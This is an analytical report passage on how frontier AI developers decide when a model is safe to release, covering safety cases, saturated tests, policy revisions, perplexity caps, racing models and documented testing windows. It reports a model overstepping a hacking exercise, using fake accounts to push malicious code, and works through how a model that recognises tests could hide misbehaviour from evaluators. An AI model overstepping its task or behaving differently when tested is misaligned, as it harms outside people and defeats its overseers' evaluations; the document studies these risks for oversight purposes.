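All three policies use numbers mostly to define when a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection. They give almost no numbers for judging whether that protection is good enough, which a developer has to decide on the day of release.

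### An argument instead of a checklist

An exit criterion can be a checklist of steps the developer must take, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the model's weights. Reviewers can quickly verify whether the developer has taken these steps, and their findings are hard to dispute. But a developer can complete the checklist and still have an unsafe model if whoever wrote the list didn't foresee how the model would fail.

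In a safety case, the developer starts from the conclusion, breaks it into smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each. The reviewer can reject the case if a claim doesn't follow from its evidence or if the claims together don't support the conclusion, even when the developer has done everything asked of it.

Early editions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Anthropic later decided that such lists were "overly rigid" for future models, and that it was better to specify what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover. In October 2025 Anthropic staff tried this approach on the models then in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but "not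 fully negligible". The report was published with an internal review and a review by METR.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a fuller example. It makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knows about. Anthropic bases the claim about misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Based on any one of these alone, it rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

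Weaker arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. Butler and Finelli distrusted that assumption for software with several backup versions. If a model could hide its aims from every test Anthropic runs, its good record in earlier generations and its good results in the latest assessment would both be misleading for the same reason.

A written argument at least lets outsiders look for such weaknesses. They can also accept its conclusion while finding its support inadequate, a result that a checklist could not record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, because it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

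But a safety case can also fail where a checklist would have helped. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, on ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. For most of a year, any argument that relied on those classifiers was weaker than it looked. Somebody needed to check regularly that they were switched on and covering what they should.

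### Tests that can no longer rule a danger out

Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than the real tasks. A model that fails them probably can't do the real tasks either, provided the testers drew out its full ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, since a model may answer every laboratory question correctly and still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't be used to distinguish them. The developer then can't show either that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

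Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but could not rule it out for this one. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but released it on 22 May under its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

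The criterion still worked here after its test had stopped working, because Anthropic treated "we can't rule it out" as a fail. That decision was easier to make because the safeguards were ready and the model could be sold with them. The same rule would be much harder to follow at a threshold where the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet, since the company would have to hold the model back over a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

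The next threshold, for automated research, has been harder to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. According to ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, and it kept its "low" risk rating, but with less confidence than before.

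METR then examined the same question with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has the same trouble keeping its own tests up to date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

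OpenAI faced the problem in cybersecurity when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. Saturated tests push developers to rely on judgement, but whether that leads to release depends on who bears the burden of proof.

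### Models that recognise a test

A test result is only informative if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

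Newer models behaved better, but the trade site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Either training had improved, or the newer models detected that they were being tested. A clean score is compatible with both explanations, but they have opposite implications for whether to release a model.

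Test results can be badly misleading if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a new model has the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, overstepping in 21% of runs when it believes the situation is real, but recognises 90% of tests and never oversteps in those. It will then overstep in about 2% of test runs, and has a 40% chance of completing 43 runs without overstepping. In that case, testers would see the number of bad runs fall from nine to none, although the model had only become better at recognising tests.

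More trials help only up to a point. If a model recognises a fraction *q* of tests, the rule of three bounds its real failure rate at 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)) after *n* clean trials, instead of 3/*n*. At 90% recognition, the developer needs ten times as many clean trials for the same assurance, and at 100% no number is enough. The developer usually doesn't know *q*. A model can mention in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without mentioning it.

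In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and in its scaling policy it declines to guarantee results for a technology that may learn to "detect and manipulate testing". A developer can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI does when it replays real work from Codex, or watch models during limited internal use. Either way, it should treat good behaviour in an obviously artificial test as weak evidence.

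### Criteria that change when they begin to bind

Developers say they will revise their frameworks as they learn, which is sensible in a field this young. But a developer learns most about a criterion when it is close to failing that criterion, which is also when it has the most to gain from changing it.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change excluded all other sophisticated insiders too, so Anthropic no longer had to show that the weights were safe from a skilled employee acting alone. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument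 is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, and outsiders can't tell whether it changed the standard because the standard was wrong or because the company couldn't meet it in time.

Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, after completing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had improved the testing, and that a quarterly schedule made teams put frequency ahead of quality. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own. Reaching it would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to think such abilities did not need ASL-3 protection at the level it had originally set.

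The February 2026 revision went much further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced this with the conditional commitments described above, because Anthropic had concluded that pausing while others continued could leave the least careful developers in front. Its additions include regular risk reports and public goals that Anthropic grades itself against. The new policy gives readers more information about Anthropic's risks but less assurance about what Anthropic will do if those risks are too high.

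OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes an exception written in advance, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* singled out this provision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Publishing these conditions in advance is better than making an unannounced change because outsiders know what to look for, though OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

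The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. Under the previous version, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest would have been rated Critical. OpenAI said it did this because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that even if society has to provide much of the response, "that does not get OpenAI off the hook".

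None of these changes proves bad faith, and a developer that never revised its criteria would keep some poor ones. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, along with a record of the differences. This lets outsiders see when criteria have been weakened, but doesn't give them time to object before the next release.

### Measures that can be gamed

One response to this vagueness is to find a single number that every developer can measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower perplexity means better predictions. To calculate it, engineers take the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of one), average the negative logarithms to get the loss, and raise *e* to that power. A model that always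 gave the correct token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, using perplexity alongside other measurements. Each limit would hold until developers had reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring how their models behave. He also published OpenAI's figures, which puts the company at some disadvantage because competitors can now see where it stands.

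Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the later model could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities.

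In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at best roughly halve the pace of progress.

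Comparing perplexity across companies is also awkward, because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. A regulator would have to specify the units and the test text, and keep that text out of every company's training data.

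Developers can also deliberately game an exit criterion. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever the letter appeared, so its perplexity would look worse and it could stay within the limit while remaining almost as capable.

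In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the time below the limit to find better training methods.

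Pachocki had anticipated several of these objections, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. He had proposed perplexity as one measurement among others. Larsen and colleagues still favour including perplexity in a wider set of limits. They consider it harder to game than a promise to "write a viable safety case", because it at least provides a definite number to argue about.

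Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set out a useful test for any such measure, although they write about limits on computing power. Restricting the measured thing should slow AI progress, even when companies rearrange their work to escape the definition, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. Perplexity does fairly well on agreement once everyone uses the same text and units, but poorly at resisting evasion. A safety case has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because it addresses the right thing but experts can read the same one and disagree.

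Pachocki's proposal also attaches its precise number to the less important condition. Perplexity would determine when developers have to stop. Reaching the milestone in understanding and monitoring would let them start again, but nobody has yet proposed a number for that milestone.

### What an outside reviewer could establish

If a criterion depends on judgement, it matters who judges and what they can see. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment is an example. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

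METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

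Later reviewers had better access but could publish less of what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Readers have to trust METR about the rest, which is somewhat better than having to trust Anthropic.

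METR's reason for agreeing in October matters more than the agreement itself. Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the danger is merely plausible, but calls for the argument to rest on other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Showing that a model is too weak to do serious harm does not show that a stronger successor is safe, even if the developer trains and monitors both in the same way. Anthropic would have to make the case again for each substantially more capable model, and METR doubted that its methods could detect when a model was no longer too weak to do serious harm.

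## Why do developers shorten testing, and would a mandatory wait stop them?

A developer has to test each more capable model afresh, and a finished model earns nothing during testing. A company without rivals might accept a long delay, since a dangerous product is bad for its business. With rivals close behind, each extra week costs more. The company may also have promised a launch date before anyone knew how the tests would go, in which case the time left for testing can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

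### What a company gains by going first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several reasons why the first company to launch may keep its lead. Users' prompts and corrections help the company improve its model, which attracts more users. Customers who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. A company with the best internal model can also use it to build the next one, although this advantage comes from having the model, not from releasing it.

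Nobody knows how large the advantage of launching first is. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all growing together, which would be unlikely if most of the market went to whoever launched first. The researchers warned that this might not last once growth slows. Leads are also short. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that leading labs took a median of between about 2.6 and 4.8 months to advance on a benchmark. A 60-day wait that bound only one developer would take up roughly 40% to 77% of that time.

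Choi and colleagues study two firms that can either launch at once or spend a period testing first. To put numbers on their game, suppose the two models are so similar that either both are unsafe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. In each period, a safe model earns 1 for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs that firm 1 in liability, after which it withdraws the model. Testing would reveal the problem with certainty, but a firm that launches first keeps 80% of the market when its rival arrives later. Each firm's expected profit is then:

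| | Rival tests first | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Launch at once | 0.26 | 0.175 |

Both firms would do better if both tested. But each firm does better by launching at once, whatever its rival does, so both launch without testing. If the first firm to launch kept only 70% of the market, launching at once would be the better choice only for a firm that expected its rival to do the same. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

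In this example, a law that made both firms wait one period would raise both firms' profits, even before counting harm to others. It works because the firms use the wait to test and would lose money by launching a model they found unsafe. When tests are poor, competition can instead delay launches, as each firm may hold back, hoping its rival will launch first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

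The firm's liability of 1 may also be a small part of the harm to society. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues calculate that the right liability is the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is consumers' gain per unit of the firm's profit. If an accident does 100 units of harm and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay 50. The firm should pay less than the full harm because it receives only part of the benefit.

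More rivals usually mean a higher risk of disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 (they don't mind losing) to 1 (they consider losing as bad as a disaster). If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower.

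With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The two-team figure rises to 67% if both teams learn how capable they each are, because a team that is only slightly ahead then knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. These percentages depend on the assumption that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, which is much too simple, since some safety work also makes a product better.

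### Testing comes last on the schedule

A company can end up shortening testing without consciously trading it for speed. Suppose it plans 120 days of training and 30 days of testing, and promises customers a launch on day 150. If training overruns by 10%, it ends on day 132 and leaves 18 days for testing, 40% less than planned. More machines can make up for only part of the loss. If testers find a serious fault in the last week, the company must either postpone the promised launch or find reasons to tolerate the fault.

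A wait counted from the final checkpoint protects testing time from overruns. If the law required 30 days between that checkpoint and release, the 12-day overrun would delay the launch to day 162 instead of shortening testing.

Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (2025) that making safety work a condition of release leads to bad work. Companies are often in a great hurry to deploy a model, and deployment is already complicated, so there is enormous pressure to finish anything that blocks it on time, even if quality suffers. Safety researchers then use their time inefficiently as they rush to meet the requirement. Greenblatt was mainly discussing rules that require companies to disclose information, but he thought the question applied to other safety requirements too.

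He also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment, and that a rule tied to public release encourages people to assume nothing dangerous happens before launch. Moving the requirement earlier, to internal deployment, would make the rush worse.

Greenblatt would prefer companies to report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, or within a month or so of a release. They would also report on unreleased models that were much more capable than their public ones and had been in internal use for some time. He concedes that a company could then deploy a dangerous model before its next report. Regulators would, in effect, be using results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one. He considers this acceptable while progress is fairly steady and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough for any model the company might train in the next six months. That margin would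 disappear if AI research sped up greatly.

The rush Greenblatt describes is plausible, and deadlines have had measurable effects of this kind on drug approvals. He also gave an AI example in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), where he wrote that Anthropic's last-minute change to its ASL-3 security standard "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". But a quarterly report has a deadline too, which was part of the problem with Anthropic's old three-monthly evaluations. Greenblatt's argument also works better against exit criteria than against waiting periods. A team that finishes its tests on day 20 of a 60-day wait can't launch any sooner, so nobody has a reason to rush it.

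### A game of release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, by Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan (2026), models the choice of a release date as a game between two firms. Qi marks the paper "Preliminary and incomplete", and some of its conclusions don't follow from its equations. The basic game is still useful for seeing how a small advantage can cause a big rush to release.

Both firms start work at time 0. In Qi's worked example, the quality of a model after time *t* is

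*q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*γt*)

where *γ* is the rate of improvement. Quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards 1. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

e^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × (its share of the market)

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts later profits. The first firm to release gets a share *α*, which is more than half, and the second gets 1 − *α*. If they release together, each gets half.

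If *γ* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, a firm with no rival waits until its model is improving by only 10% per unit of time, the rate at which delay reduces its profits. That happens at time ln(11), or about 2.40, when quality is 0.91. Releasing then is worth 0.715 to a firm with the whole market, after allowing for the delay.

If there is a rival and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, the other firm has no reason to hurry once the first has released. It can wait until time 2.40 and earn 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. Early on, that is more than a firm could earn by releasing a poor model first. The two payoffs become equal at about time 0.72, after which each firm would rather release first. Neither can safely wait any longer, so the first release comes at 0.72, with a quality of 0.51.

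The result is very sensitive to the first firm's share:

| First firm's share | First release | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |

A later release would be better for society. Qi sets the harm from each release at (1 − *q*)², where *q* is quality, and finds the release time *t* that maximises e^(−*rt*)[*q*/2 − *λ*(1 − *q*)²], where *λ* is the weight on harm. With *λ* = 1, the best time is 2.64, at a quality of 0.93; with *λ* = 10, it is 3.29.

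A lone firm that cares nothing about harm therefore releases at 2.40, close to the social optimum of 2.64, and nearly all of the loss comes from the race. This is partly because Qi assumes that better models are safer and that a perfect one does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that makes mistakes, but not for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because such a model becomes more dangerous as it improves unless its safeguards improve too.

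Qi also concludes that both firms release at 0.72, but the payoffs imply otherwise. If they released together, each would earn half the value at that date, or 0.24, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. We should therefore expect one firm to release early and the other much later. The first release is still premature, and a single unsafe model may be enough to cause the harm.

### Do rivals launch together?

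Qi predicts that competing firms will release at almost the same time, and cites four frontier launches from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "within six days" in November 2025, but the dates Qi gives run from 12 to 24 November. Even a tighter cluster wouldn't support Qi's game, because its payoffs actually imply one early release and one late one.

Some clustering of releases is also due to chance. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts a frontier release every 38 days on average in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days so far in 2026. If launches happened at random at the 2025 rate, four would fall within 12 days about once a year. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five launches in 16 days in July 2026, but at the 2026 rate that should happen by chance several times a year.

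Individual cases are better evidence that companies watch each other. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic scheduled launches for the same date and time, and Anthropic then moved its own 15 minutes earlier, ForkLog reported. Fifteen minutes makes no difference to testing, and a company can time a launch just as easily by holding back a finished model as by rushing an unfinished one.

The launch of GPT-5.5 that April is more informative. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) notes that it came a week after Anthropic's latest model. OpenAI released it first in ChatGPT and Codex, and planned to open it to outside developers' software after it finished adding cybersecurity guardrails. OpenAI thus launched before all the safeguard work was done, but only in the products that were ready. Qi also mentions unnamed industry sources who said managers overruled staff requests for delay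 in late 2025. If confirmed, their accounts would be direct evidence of shortened testing.

### A quality standard that amounts to a date

Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome for society. If a regulator requires a quality of 0.93, neither firm can release before time 2.64, and both release then because waiting longer would only lose them money.

But quality in this game depends only on development time, so "reach a quality of 0.93" and "spend 2.64 units of time on development" are the same rule, as Qi acknowledges. The result shows that blocking early releases helps, but not that a quality criterion works better than a mandatory wait.

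The two rules can lead to different release dates when progress is uncertain. Suppose a firm's models improve at half the expected rate. At time 2.64, its model has a quality of only 0.73. The time rule would let the firm release it then, but the quality standard would block release until 5.28. If the models instead improve twice as fast as expected, they reach the required quality of 0.93 at 1.32, but the time rule would make the firm wait another 1.32 needlessly. Qi makes a similar argument in an extension where quality varies at random.

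This is a good argument for criteria, provided the regulator can measure quality. If tests saturate, or models recognise that they are being tested, the regulator may pass the 0.73 model by mistake. Qi also admits that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay in practice.

### Would a wait make the model worse?

Qi finds that a mandatory wait backfires, and calls this the most striking result in the paper. Under this rule, a firm announces that its model is finished, freezes it, and may release it only after a wait of *Δ*. Qi argues that firms would still release at 0.72, so they would announce earlier to make room for the wait. With a wait of 0.3, they would announce at 0.42, and quality would fall from 0.51 to 0.34.

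The proof doesn't support this. A firm that announces first, at time *a*, earns

e^(−*r*(*a* + *Δ*)) × *q*(*a*) × *α* = e^(−*rΔ*) × [e^(−*ra*) × *q*(*a*) × *α*]

The part in square brackets is what it would have earned by releasing at time *a* with no wait. The wait multiplies both this and the second firm's profit by e^(−*rΔ*), which is about 0.97 here. Because every option loses the same share of its value, about 3%, the best option stays the same. The firms still announce at 0.72, with a quality of 0.51, and release at 1.02.

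Qi does this division in the appendix and gets back the original condition, but then concludes that the announcement comes earlier by *Δ*. This is a mistake, because a firm that announced at 0.42 would earn about 0.19, when it could earn 0.28 by letting its rival go first.

So in this game, a wait doesn't change the quality of the frozen model, and society gets the same half-finished model a little later. Freezing prevents the firm from improving the model, which would reach a quality of 0.64 if the firm could work on it until 1.02. Outside the game, a developer that can't change a model under review can't retrain it to fix the faults that testers find. If every repair restarts the waiting period, the developer also has a reason to leave smaller faults unfixed.

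If firms could keep working during a wait, they could start it with an unfinished version, so the wait would not necessarily improve quality, contrary to what Qi suggests. With a wait of 0.3, a firm would announce at 0.42, keep improving the model, and release at 0.72 as before.

| Rule | Announcement | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, frozen model (Qi's conclusion) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
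| Wait of 0.3, frozen model (from Qi's payoffs) | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, work continues (from Qi's payoffs) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

A mandatory waiting period may not delay the release if developers can change the model during it, because they can start the period early. If they can't change the model, the wait delays the release but also delays repairs.

Qi's game also leaves out the main reason for a wait, because nobody in it learns anything after the announcement. Qi accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if it helped separate good models from bad ones. In the game by Choi and colleagues, waiting firms test their models and drop the unsafe ones, and the same kind of delay prevents the worst outcome.

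A wait can help even when the model doesn't change, provided other people use the time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares releasing a model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, so that attackers stay one generation behind. In the simulated public releases, attack frequency rose as models advanced, from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview. A panel of language models supplied the inputs, so the exact figures mean little, but defenders can use a head start to find and repair weaknesses.

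### Waiting alone or together

A company that waits voluntarily bears the whole cost of the delay and has to hope its rivals will follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two rational firms would stop.

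They assume that the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm advances, and that beyond some point each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop by that point, because a firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and no longer have a reason to continue. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until a disaster happens.

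Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous because their teams learned how close their rivals were, which encourages the leader to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop too. A mandatory waiting period could supply this second kind of information fairly easily, because anyone who knows when the waiting period began can check whether a company released too soon.

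*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with a rule that binds all of them. In its example, three labs race through the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and expects to win customers from the others by arriving earlier. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as would be required under a common rule. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race and would last 69 months under the common rule.

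Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so these aren't forecasts. The more general result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to everyone, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. When all three labs are nearly level, the rivals may even speed up if the prize is small enough.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a single company's promises. According to the University of Chicago's account of their work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. But they also find that in a crowded market, firms keep racing even when they expect to lose on average by doing so, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway.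 In both analyses, developers have a selfish reason to want a common rule.

A national law may not apply widely enough to stop developers from shortening testing. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. If one country imposed a 60-day wait, a developer could launch elsewhere on the first day and still keep most of the advantage of releasing before its competitors.

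Even with a worldwide wait before public release, companies could still use their new models internally to build the next ones. Gan finds that labs can also race harder when safety rules make racing less dangerous. In Gan's example, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% leads labs to raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also followed a common limit on research.

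## How long have frontier models been tested before release?

If competition shortens testing, past releases should show signs of it. Developers rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, so most public figures are for outside testers, who often get access only near the end of testing. Developers don't promise these testers a set amount of time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluations "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them "as appropriate".

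### Documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen, Substack, June 2026) lists the testing windows that developers and testers had disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The windows in the table below come from this list, except those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

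Besides METR and the UK AI Security Institute, the testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models; and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing window | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before launch | Not listed |
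| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Various snapshots |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Not listed |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Not listed |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
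| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Not listed |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo | Less than 1 week | Early snapshot (UK institute) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Not listed |
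| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo | Not stated; first access 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
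| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version |

Ten of the 14 testing windows of known length since September 2024 lasted eight days or less. METR had the most time with GPT-5. It received a checkpoint on 10 July, 20 business days before launch, and its evaluation took three of those four weeks. Twenty business days is the minimum in the EU's code of practice for what is appropriate for most evaluations.

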